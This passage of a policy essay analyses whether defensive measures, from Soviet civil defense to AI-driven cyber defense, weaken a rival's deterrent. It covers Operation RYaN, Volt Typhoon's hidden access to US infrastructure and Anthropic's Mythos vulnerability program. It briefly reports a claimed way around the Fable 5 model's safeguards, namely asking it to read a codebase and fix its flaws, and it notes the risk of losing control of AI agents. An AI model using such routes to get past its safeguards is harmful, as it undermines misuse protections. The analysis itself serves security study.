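These estimates partly support Jones. The Soviet population was about 260 million, so in the worst case about a fifth of it or more would die, roughly the share that the Pentagon in the 1960s considered enough to deter an attack. If "low tens of millions" means 20 to 30 million casualties, a week of preparation would reduce deaths to between 10 and 15 million, or about 5 percent of the population.

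But the third row depends on generous assumptions. The analysts assumed that the Soviet strike would find American forces on ordinary peacetime alert and that American retaliation would not aim at the population, and they counted casualties only for the first month. They also found that even a week of preparation could not prevent massive damage to industry, the other half of the Pentagon's standard. The Soviet Union was still building new factories next to old ones, which made its economy easier to destroy.

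Evacuation, like the interceptors in the invented example, helps a country more if it attacks first. A government that plans to strike can choose the date and empty its cities beforehand, while one that is attacked by surprise suffers the outcome in the first row of the table.

Evacuation would save more Soviet lives than any other step, but the Soviet Union could not hide the evacuation of a hundred cities. The CIA pointed out that full Soviet preparations could lead an opponent to raise the readiness of its forces, and that casualties might then be higher because the retaliation would be larger. If the Soviet Union evacuated its cities before a first strike to limit its losses from retaliation, the United States could use several days' warning to send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert, so the strike would destroy fewer of them.

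This is a good reason to accept the CIA's main judgment that civil defense would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The Soviet Union didn't behave as if it expected to rely on the programme, either. There was no evidence that it had ever practiced evacuating a large city, and the parts of the programme that the CIA could price took less than 1 percent of estimated defense spending. Pipes was right, and the CIA agreed, that Soviet military writing treated civil defense as part of fighting a war, but planning to survive a war doesn't necessarily make a military more willing to start one.

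Soviet civil defense was a sensitive subject in Washington. An internal memo from the CIA (1977) warned that the State Department's intelligence bureau was trying to get Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to stop the agency from publishing an unclassified paper on it. A Carter administration memo held by the National Security Archive predicted that the intelligence findings would affect the debate over the SALT arms control talks. It also predicted demands for an American civil defense programme, since the United States had almost none.

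The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that the gap between Soviet and American civil defense was itself destabilizing, because Soviet leaders might believe that they could strike and survive the response. It claimed that a similar American programme would make both sides safer. In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on evacuation plans, shelters and other protection, but Congress never funded the plan in full.

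Matching civil defence programmes would have removed one side's advantage, but both governments would still have had a reason to evacuate first in a crisis. Each would also have had to judge whether the other's evacuation was a precaution or the start of an attack.

### Blood banks and vaccinations as signs of war

In May 1981, at a KGB conference in Moscow, the Soviet leadership announced Operation RYaN (an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a project to detect Western preparations for a surprise first strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) describes a February 1983 telegram that told KGB officers in London what to look for. Their tasks included finding possible places of shelter and evacuation and estimating how much blood the blood banks held.

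A longer list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), survives in East German files and has a section on civil defense. It told officers to watch for mass blood drives, especially in suburbs and rural areas where the government might put military hospitals or evacuees. Other signs were the movement of blood stocks to safer places, the early discharge of hospital patients, the distribution of special medicines, and "prophylactic vaccinations", particularly in factories that would matter for rebuilding.

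Most of the medical signs were changes, such as a hospital suddenly adding beds rather than simply having many. According to Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who contributed to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the underlying assumption was that visible departures from peacetime norms could reveal a decision to attack. The telegram's question about blood stocks fits this assumption, since an officer has to know the normal level to notice a rise.

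The method was very likely to produce false alarms. The catalogue eventually contained 292 indicators, and Fischer found no sign that the KGB or its East German partner had ranked or weighted them. If each had a 2 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, analysts would see about six signs of war every month (292 × 0.02 = 5.84) even when nobody was planning one. For example, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu in late 1976, and no war followed.

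Reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

### How far did Soviet leaders believe the reports?

Gordievsky also claimed that RYaN nearly helped cause a nuclear war. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said the KGB feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), which Fischer wrote, concluded that the war scare "was for real."

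Later evidence mostly contradicts Gordievsky's account of RYaN. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries to show that the project was still at the research stage during Able Archer. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Wolf considered the project a burdensome waste of time. The two services did not settle the full list of indicators until 1986. The surviving catalogue dates from 1984, so it is unclear whether anyone was watching for vaccinations in November 1983, although officers in London had certainly received the instruction about blood.

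Fischer himself had changed his view by 2014, writing that the East German files allowed a more balanced interpretation and that the Soviets were nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots." He thought both sides really feared war, even though the threat was not real. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB when RYaN began and led the Soviet Union in 1983, had told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was unwilling to start one.

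The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990 and instead concluded that Soviet leaders had been seriously concerned about a sudden strike. Its evidence included recalled reservists, unusual military deployments and an unprecedented emphasis on civil defense exercises. Pipes had treated Soviet civil defense as preparation to win a war, while the board treated it as evidence that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Civil defense fits both explanations, and neither would reassure a rival, since even a government that fears an attack may decide to launch first.

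Some Soviet forces did go on alert during Able Archer. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts argued in 1984 that Moscow had not expected an attack, because the alert was limited to selected air units. The PFIAB objected, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, that the analysts had never specified which precautions they would expect to see if Moscow had expected an attack.

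Miles offers better evidence for the view that the exercise caused little Soviet alarm. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on November 9, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when a real attack would have been most likely. The Soviet Politburo did not discuss the exercise at its next two meetings. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles convincing on RYaN and warns against using American intelligence reports to establish what Soviet leaders thought. However, many Russian files remain closed, and Schaefer and colleagues had no RYaN report from November 1983 to examine.

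This dispute has limited relevance to civil defense, because even in the PFIAB's account, the Soviet air force was responding to a large military exercise. No available evidence connects the alert to American blood banks, hospitals or vaccinations.

The supposed scare may have had a calming effect. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, chose not to raise the readiness of American forces in response to the Soviet alert. Torigian also notes that Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow partly because he believed the Soviets were afraid.

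### Smallpox vaccination before the invasion of Iraq

The KGB's idea that vaccination could precede a war was plausible. On December 13, 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush announced that American troops who might serve in high-risk areas would receive smallpox vaccine. He also offered it to health and emergency workers, but said the government had no information that a smallpox attack was imminent. The military vaccinated about 450,000 people within six months. Fewer than 40,000 civilians received the vaccine, although the government had hoped for several hundred thousand.

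Many commentators correctly connected the vaccination campaign to the coming war in Iraq, where the troops were being sent. Some also inferred that Washington had reason to think Iraq possessed smallpox. That inference was unreliable, because vaccination showed only what American officials feared. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no smallpox weapons.

The case is a weak test of how vaccination affects a rival. Congress had authorized the use of force two months earlier, and tens of thousands of American troops were already in the region, so Iraq could learn very little from the vaccinations that it could not learn from the troops. Any Iraqi reaction to the vaccinations would also be almost impossible to separate from its reaction to the approaching army. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have responded in the way that most worries strategists.

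### Did any rival change its forces?

The United States responded to Soviet civil defense mainly with studies, arguments and budget proposals. President Carter's 1978 directive on civil defense, PD-41, kept nuclear forces as the main basis of deterrence. American war plans did aim weapons at leaders' bunkers, and the CIA noted that every fixed leadership shelter it had identified was vulnerable to direct attack. The bunkers are only a partial exception, though, because they protected officials' ability to run a war and not only civilians.

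A sudden surge in protection should alarm a rival more than steady protection of this kind, because a government that empties its cities has probably concluded that war is close. The rival can learn little about a government's plans for next week from a shelter that has stood under a factory for ten years. Both the CIA's remark about readiness and the KGB's list of indicators rest on this reasoning. Intelligence services therefore expected surges to matter, but neither superpower evacuated its cities in a crisis, so the Cold War never fully tested that expectation.

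The closest American example of civil defense alarming a rival came during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In a televised speech on July 25, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defense, largely to find and stock fallout shelters. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told a visiting American official that he regarded the speech as close to a declaration of war. But Kennedy had also asked for over $3 billion in extra military spending and for authority to call up reserves, so Khrushchev's anger doesn't show how he would have reacted to the shelters alone.

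A permanent shelter programme may cause less alarm in a crisis but also remove a warning that the rival depends on. In 1978, Soviet leaders could not protect most city dwellers without an evacuation that would give the United States days of warning. If they had already built enough good shelters for everyone, they could have attacked without that warning. The Soviet Union was far from having enough shelters, with room for only 10 to 20 percent of its urban population.

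## Does AI protection of civilian networks weaken a rival's power to retaliate?

Protecting civilian networks with AI would do almost nothing to weaken a rival's nuclear retaliation. In the invented example, country B has 30 warheads left after a first strike. It can land all 30 whether or not country A has repaired the software in its hospitals, water plants and power stations. Shelters could reduce deaths in a nuclear war, but secure software would hardly reduce them. So the answer to the first of the five test questions, whether a defense weakens a weapon the rival relies on for deterrence, is no for nuclear missiles.

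The second question is whether the defense works better against a weakened retaliation than against a first strike. Interceptors run out, but once a water company has repaired a software flaw, the flaw stays closed however many times an attacker tries it. A first strike in cyberspace also does little to weaken the other side's reply. Gompert and Saunders point out in *The Paradox of Power* (2011), a U.S. National Defense University book on American and Chinese vulnerability, that launching a cyberattack doesn't make a country less exposed to one.

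Two small qualifications apply. The people who restore machines after an attack can be overwhelmed, so they would cope better with a weak attack than a strong one. And a government planning a war could choose a date to disconnect important networks and change every password, much as the Soviet government could have emptied its cities before striking.

The third question is whether the defense protects only its owner. When a company such as Cisco repairs a flaw in its network equipment, customers in any country can usually install the repair. The repair also works against both sides' hackers, so if A finds and repairs a flaw in software that B uses too, A's own spies lose a way into B's machines.

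This sharing has limits. China has been replacing foreign software in government offices and state companies, so the two countries have less software in common than they once did. Intruder detection isn't shared, since a model that monitors one power company's network protects only that company. But repairing common software is generally much less one-sided than building a national missile defense.

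### Hidden access to American infrastructure

One reason to worry is that AI defense could weaken a rival's non-nuclear threats. A rival can gain hidden access to networks in peacetime so that it can disrupt them later, which is called pre-positioning. If China could cut off power and water in the United States this way, American leaders might hesitate to join a war over Taiwan. An AI defense that found and removed the hidden access would take that leverage away.

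The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years.

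The agencies judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment. They inferred this from the hackers' targets and behavior. A spy would normally copy documents, but after stealing passwords these intruders did little except study the network and renew their access. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley 2026) reports that Microsoft had been more cautious in May 2023, with only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia.

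The campaign continued after it became public. In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a second network of hijacked devices that the group used to hide the origin of its intrusions. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the group began building this network before American authorities took down an earlier one in December 2023, and relied on it more afterward. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The victims also included Energy Department facilities, according to unnamed sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

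China denies all of this. In April 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published *Volt Typhoon*, a report which claims that the group has more in common with ransomware criminals and that American agencies invented the Chinese connection to get larger budgets. Trellix, a security company, accused the center of misrepresenting Western research, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. The ransomware explanation is also hard to reconcile with the hackers' behavior, because criminals who make money by locking files and demanding payment have little reason to stay hidden in a water company's network for years.

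Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. The Wall Street Journal reported that at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," according to a passage quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025), but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. In *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, Paganini (2025) identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official. Eight months earlier, in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), Wang had told state television that the virus center's report had uncovered an American scandal.

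In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the newspaper's account "complete disinformation" and complained of American cyberattacks on China's own critical infrastructure. There is much less public evidence for those attacks than for Volt Typhoon, but American agencies would be unlikely to publish it. Each country may therefore have some hidden access to the other's networks.

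### Mutual vulnerability as a restraint

Gompert and Saunders wrote well before the Volt Typhoon reports, but they give the fullest argument that this kind of exposure can keep the peace. They thought neither the United States nor China could defend its networks against an attacker as capable as the other. Malicious programs averaged 170 lines of code, while advanced defensive software had five to ten million. Since both economies depended on computer networks, each government had reason to fear retaliation if it attacked first.

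In their view, a country needs deterrence when adequate defense is impossible or too expensive and the expected harm is large. Deterrence can work when the country can retaliate powerfully, the attacker would lose more than it gained, and the country could identify the attacker well enough to make its threat credible. They thought a serious attack would probably come during a crisis, when the attacker's identity would be fairly obvious.

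AI could upset this arrangement by giving only one side an adequate defense. Suppose A and B can each disrupt the other's electricity and payments for 20 days. A then builds an AI defense that limits B to causing two days of disruption, while B's networks stay as exposed as before. A can now threaten 20 days of disruption while risking only two. This resembles Jervis's worry about protecting cities.

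A one-sided defense could also undermine the agreement that Gompert and Saunders wanted. *Sino-American Strategic Restraint in an Age of Vulnerability* (2012), a shorter version of their argument, proposes that each country pledge not to be the first to attack networks critical to the other's well-being. They say such a pledge can be relied on in a crisis only if it rests on fear of retaliation. In the example, A would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

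But this leverage is far smaller than that of a nuclear deterrent. Gompert and Saunders note that most network failures last days or weeks, and that even large cyberattacks could be "mild and fleeting" compared with nuclear war. B would still have its nuclear weapons, and A would have another reason for restraint because the two economies are connected. When the book appeared, for instance, American systems cleared Chinese credit card accounts, so a Chinese attack on those systems would have hurt China even if the United States never responded.

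Mutual vulnerability also creates dangers. Modern forces depend on networks to find targets and pass on orders, so each side can gain by disrupting the other's networks before its own go down. Gompert and Saunders warned that this could turn a confrontation into a war. Some military communications run over civilian infrastructure, so protecting that infrastructure would reduce the temptation to attack it early. Gompert and Saunders never suggested leaving networks exposed for the sake of stability, and they considered defense essential against lesser attackers.

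### Can hidden access deter?

A threat can only deter someone who knows about it. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles without making them easier to intercept, but if China showed the United States which power companies' networks it had entered, the companies could remove the intruders. A small demonstration attack would also reveal the intrusion, and Gompert and Saunders add that the victim might mistake it for the start of a war.

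A government can get around this problem by letting its rival know that it has access without saying where. If the American account of the Geneva meeting is right, China did roughly that. According to SecurityWeek, American officials concluded that the intrusions were meant to scare the United States over Taiwan. By publishing its findings, CISA also told the American public what China might be able to do. Defenders can rarely be sure that they have found every intruder, so the threat can remain even after they find one.

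A vague threat is still weaker than a visible one, because American leaders cannot know how much disruption to expect and may discount the warning. Chinese leaders also cannot be sure that access they gained two years ago will work when they need it.

Hidden access may be better suited to delaying American forces on their way to Taiwan than to retaliation. China might, for instance, want to disrupt ports or communications on Guam, and secrecy would help it do so by surprise. If delay is the real purpose, removing the access is ordinary deterrence by denial. The known facts fit both purposes, and China may well have both in mind.

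Routine updates do not reliably remove this kind of access. A patch repairs the flaw that let the hackers in, but Volt Typhoon mostly stays in by using stolen usernames and passwords. Because passwords change, the hackers have to come back for new ones. According to CISA, they probably copied one organization's password database from three servers over four years, and they copied another's twice in nine months.

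Each time hackers return to renew a foothold, defenders have a chance to catch them, so AI detection could make a large difference. Suppose the hackers have 100 footholds and renew each one twice a year, or ten times in five years. If defenders catch 10 percent of the renewals, about 35 footholds survive the five years (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If AI raises the catch rate to 30 percent, only about three survive.

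This calculation leaves out new break-ins and the hackers' efforts to avoid detection. CISA found signs that the hackers sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look suspicious. A detection model trained on normal behavior is less likely to catch an intruder who imitates that behavior. But the calculation shows that a defense doesn't have to be perfect to reduce hidden access over time.

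If China saw that it was losing its access, it might be tempted to use that access while it still could. In peacetime this would make little sense, because an attack on American power stations could start the war that the access was supposed to prevent. The temptation would be stronger in a crisis if Chinese leaders already expected to fight.

### How far does AI favor the defender?

AI can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on a rival's leverage depends partly on who gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a model of software flaws to study this question. Their model suggested that when both sides invest more in the same activity, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

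Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same share of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 9 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 25 |
| 90 percent | 90 | 9 |
| 99 percent | 99 | about 1 |

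Better tools for finding software vulnerabilities help the attacker when both sides are bad at finding them, because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds. Once both sides can find nearly all of them, few remain that only the attacker has found. AI tools could therefore favor defense if they become good enough, even though attackers have them too.

The table assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds and that everyone installs the repairs. If a machine's owner never installs them, the attacker can use all 99 flaws in the last row against that machine, and better AI helps only the attacker. This matters for infrastructure because CISA found that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organizations with limited security, and that the hackers hid behind old routers that their makers no longer supported. AI might make large banks much safer while leaving small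 water companies more exposed.

Finding a flaw is also easier than repairing it. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and repaired 43 of them. Outside a contest, the owner of a power station must also decide whether it is safe to shut down equipment and install the repair.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed nine common arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He found 44 ways AI might matter and concluded that there is no single answer to whether it favors attackers or defenders. For example, attackers need only one success, but they have to get past every layer of defense, and AI could affect both. He calls his assessments preliminary.

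Lohn also notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including cost, damage and the power to coerce, and these can move in different directions. For instance, AI might reduce the total damage from cybercrime, but a skilled government hacking team could still have the access it needs to threaten a few important power stations, and deterrence depends on that access.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them watch more systems and respond faster. He worried that this could reverse, partly because the most capable models cost so much to run. If a thorough AI inspection cost $10,000 per network, a country with 10,000 important networks would have to spend $100 million to inspect them all, while an attacker could pick ten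 and spend $100,000.

Shared software reduces this disadvantage, since one inspection of a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the resulting repair. Such inspections don't help with stolen passwords or badly configured equipment, which differ from one network to the next.

Withers's other concerns are reliability and speed. Attackers can tolerate an AI system's mistakes more easily than a hospital can. AI that could carry out an entire attack without human help would also remove one of the main limits on cyber warfare. He thinks cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly because sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of work.

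If AI shortened that work to hours, hidden access would matter less, because a government could create new footholds when a crisis began instead of maintaining them for years. The rival could then quickly rebuild the leverage that AI defense removed, unless the defense could also keep out the new attacks. Withers wrote in September 2025 that AI systems had only begun to show this ability, but they have improved quickly since.

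According to Help Net Security, the October 2026 findings on Volt Typhoon show that the hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in systems that organizations use to manage their networks. Two of the flaws have identification numbers from 2026, so the group was still acquiring new ones after AI tools for finding flaws had become widely available. Many victims may not have had AI defense, so the findings are weak evidence of how well it works where people use it. They do suggest that defenders had not yet taken away China's ability to break into networks.

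The choice of targets is also a warning for AI defense. By breaking into a management system, the hackers could control many machines at once without moving through the network step by step. An AI system with the authority to isolate machines and close accounts would be just as valuable to an intruder. Withers cites this kind of risk in warning against centralizing defenses too much.

A rival could lose much of its leverage long before a country had secured every network. A few hundred large utilities, ports and telephone companies probably account for most of the disruption that would influence a president, and they can afford good defenses. China would then be less able to discourage American intervention over Taiwan, but its ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike would be unchanged.

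### Command networks, missiles and data centers

Nuclear command networks affect deterrence much more directly than a hospital's network does, because they carry warnings of attack and orders to launch. If hackers could block those orders, a country might be unable to use the missiles that survived an attack. Protecting these networks is like putting interceptors around missile silos, so a rival that does not plan to strike first has little to fear.

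The danger to nuclear command networks is real enough to justify protecting them. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reports that in the 1990s someone discovered a hidden way into the American naval system that transmits launch orders to submarines. Better protection could also calm a crisis, because commanders who trust their networks have less reason to launch early for fear of losing control and are less likely to mistake a computer fault for an attack. Each nuclear power could therefore benefit when its rival protects these networks.

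Adding AI to these networks would not automatically make them safer, because new software brings new flaws. Futter quotes an American general who thought the command system's age might protect it, since modern hacking techniques did not work on some of the old equipment. Extra checks to block unauthorized orders can also delay authorized ones.

Cyberattacks on missiles before launch raise the opposite problem. In 2016 American officials were considering such attacks, called "left of launch," as an addition to missile defense. The attacks would serve the same purpose as interceptors but disable the missiles on the ground. Futter thought this changed the mission from protection to preemption. An interceptor is fired after a launch, while a cyberattack would probably have to come before one and would depend on already having broken into the rival's networks.

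Such attacks could make a shield that is far too small on its own almost sufficient. In the invented example, A's 40 interceptors reduced B's retaliation from 30 warheads to 15. Suppose a cyberattack first disables 20 of the 30. A can then fire four interceptors at each of the remaining ten. If each interceptor still has an independent one-in-two chance of hitting, all four miss a given warhead only one time in 16, so on average fewer than one warhead lands.

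B can count A's interceptors, but it could not easily find out whether A was able to do this, because only A would know about the relevant flaws in B's missiles. Futter expected Russia and China to respond by keeping forces on higher alert or building more weapons, even if the United States intended the attacks only for smaller adversaries. He considered China especially exposed because its arsenal was smaller. Whatever officials call them, such attacks fail the first test question as clearly as a national missile shield does.

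AI data centers could become another exception. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to building an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing the data centers. Protecting the data centers against hackers would weaken this threat and might leave a rival to choose between accepting the project and using physical force. But the same protection would keep criminals and spies from stealing the models. No government is publicly known to rely on such a deterrent.

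## When does AI cyber defense look like preparation for attack?

If country A repairs the software in its hospitals and power stations, country B's nuclear missiles remain as dangerous as before. B may still worry about the tools A uses, because an AI system that can find a software flaw can often work out how to exploit it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave hacking exercises to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic offers to defenders. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

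AI cyber defense therefore does badly on two of the five test questions. A could use the same model to attack that it uses to make repairs, and B cannot count or observe a model the way it can count interceptors and observe their tests. B has the most reason for alarm when A holds a long list of unrepaired flaws, keeps its best tools to itself, works inside B's networks, or loses control of its AI agents.

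### A list of repairs is also a list of ways in

Suppose an AI system in country A finds 1,000 flaws in software that country B also uses. After 90 days, most owners have installed fixes for 600 of them. Attackers can still use the other 400 against anyone who runs the software. A's defenders see these flaws as repairs they have yet to finish, but B's planners see them as ways into B's banks and railways that A knows about and B does not.

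The 400 flaws also endanger A, but less than they endanger B. A knows where they are, so it can watch for attempts to use them or disconnect the worst-affected machines. B cannot take these precautions because it does not know about the flaws.

Some owners will not have installed the repairs, so the 600 repaired flaws will remain in their systems. Attackers can locate a repaired flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If B's companies install updates more slowly than A's, each repair that A publishes may briefly make B easier to attack.

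New discoveries keep the list from running out. If A found another 1,000 flaws every 90 days, and owners repaired half of the leftover flaws in each later period, the list would level off at 800 flaws at the end of each period: 400 from the latest period, 200 from the one before, 100 from the one before that, and so on. A would then always have hundreds of usable flaws without deciding to stockpile them.

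These numbers overstate what A could do with the list, since many flaws only crash a program or help someone already inside the network. If one flaw in 20 lets a hacker in from outside, 400 flaws give A 20 ways in. That is still a lot. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

B might learn something about A's intentions from which software A searches for flaws. If both countries use a program, A has a defensive reason to find and repair its flaws. But searching a program that only Chinese or Russian railways run would do nothing for A's defense, so B would be right to suspect another purpose.

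### What Project Glasswing has found and repaired

The best-documented real list of software flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. When Anthropic (2026) launched the project on April 7, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

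Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table compares the figures for this work in May and November. The May figures come from the same update and from the disclosure page as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from a later version of that page (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws that other Claude models found.

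| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a repair | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Twelve percent is far below the 60 percent in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the 5,087 reports were less than 90 days old, and some may be mistaken. On the other hand, the 12 percent is based on available repairs, which Anthropic warns users may not have installed.

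Repairs are slow mainly because people have to make them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Power and water companies are probably slow to make repairs too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that it is "really, really difficult" for many infrastructure providers to repair flaws.

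Some security researchers think Anthropic has exaggerated what it found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on its summary page. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information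 and so competes with Anthropic for customers' attention, but its counts use Anthropic's own data.

If the critics are right, the list contains fewer exploitable flaws than reported, but the real ones stay unpatched for longer. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two.

A rival might pay more attention to flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but not reported. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and maintainers had received reports of 1,862 of these. Some of the remaining 4,147 are probably duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it knows of many real flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. This explanation is believable, since checking and writing up thousands of flaws takes time. However, a Chinese planner cannot confirm it or rule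 out that an American intelligence agency has seen the list.

Secrecy is also normal practice. Researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix is released, so that users in every country can update before criminals learn of it. But for up to three months, the finder knows about a flaw that a rival government may not.

### Who may use the best models?

As argued in the previous section, repairs to common software protect both sides, but access to Mythos Preview, the model that finds the flaws, is much less equal. Every organization Anthropic named at the launch of Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, is headquartered in the United States. They could use the model to inspect their private code, but a Chinese bank could not use it to inspect its own.

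Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model. Limiting access was meant to give defenders a head start over criminals, but rival governments without access don't get that head start either. In June the company gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

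That month Anthropic also released two stronger models. Mythos 5 went to selected users, and Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, went to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using either model (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off the models for everyone.

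The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company added that other public models could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day.

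If that account is accurate, the case shows how hard it is to tell repair from attack. American officials could question the company and test the model themselves, yet they still treated a request for repairs as a possible danger. Chinese officials have far less information and are likely to be more suspicious.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

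For several days, only American organizations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. Allies were affected too. Techzine reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing, although some early participants kept Mythos Preview. The restrictions were brief, and preventing misuse is a reasonable aim, but a rival could reasonably conclude that Washington can turn a commercial defense into a national one within hours, and that American agencies will see new models before anyone in China does.

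No company is likely to keep such a lead for long. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites skeptics who say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But OpenAI is also American, so its model did little to reduce the gap between the two countries.

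### How has China reacted?

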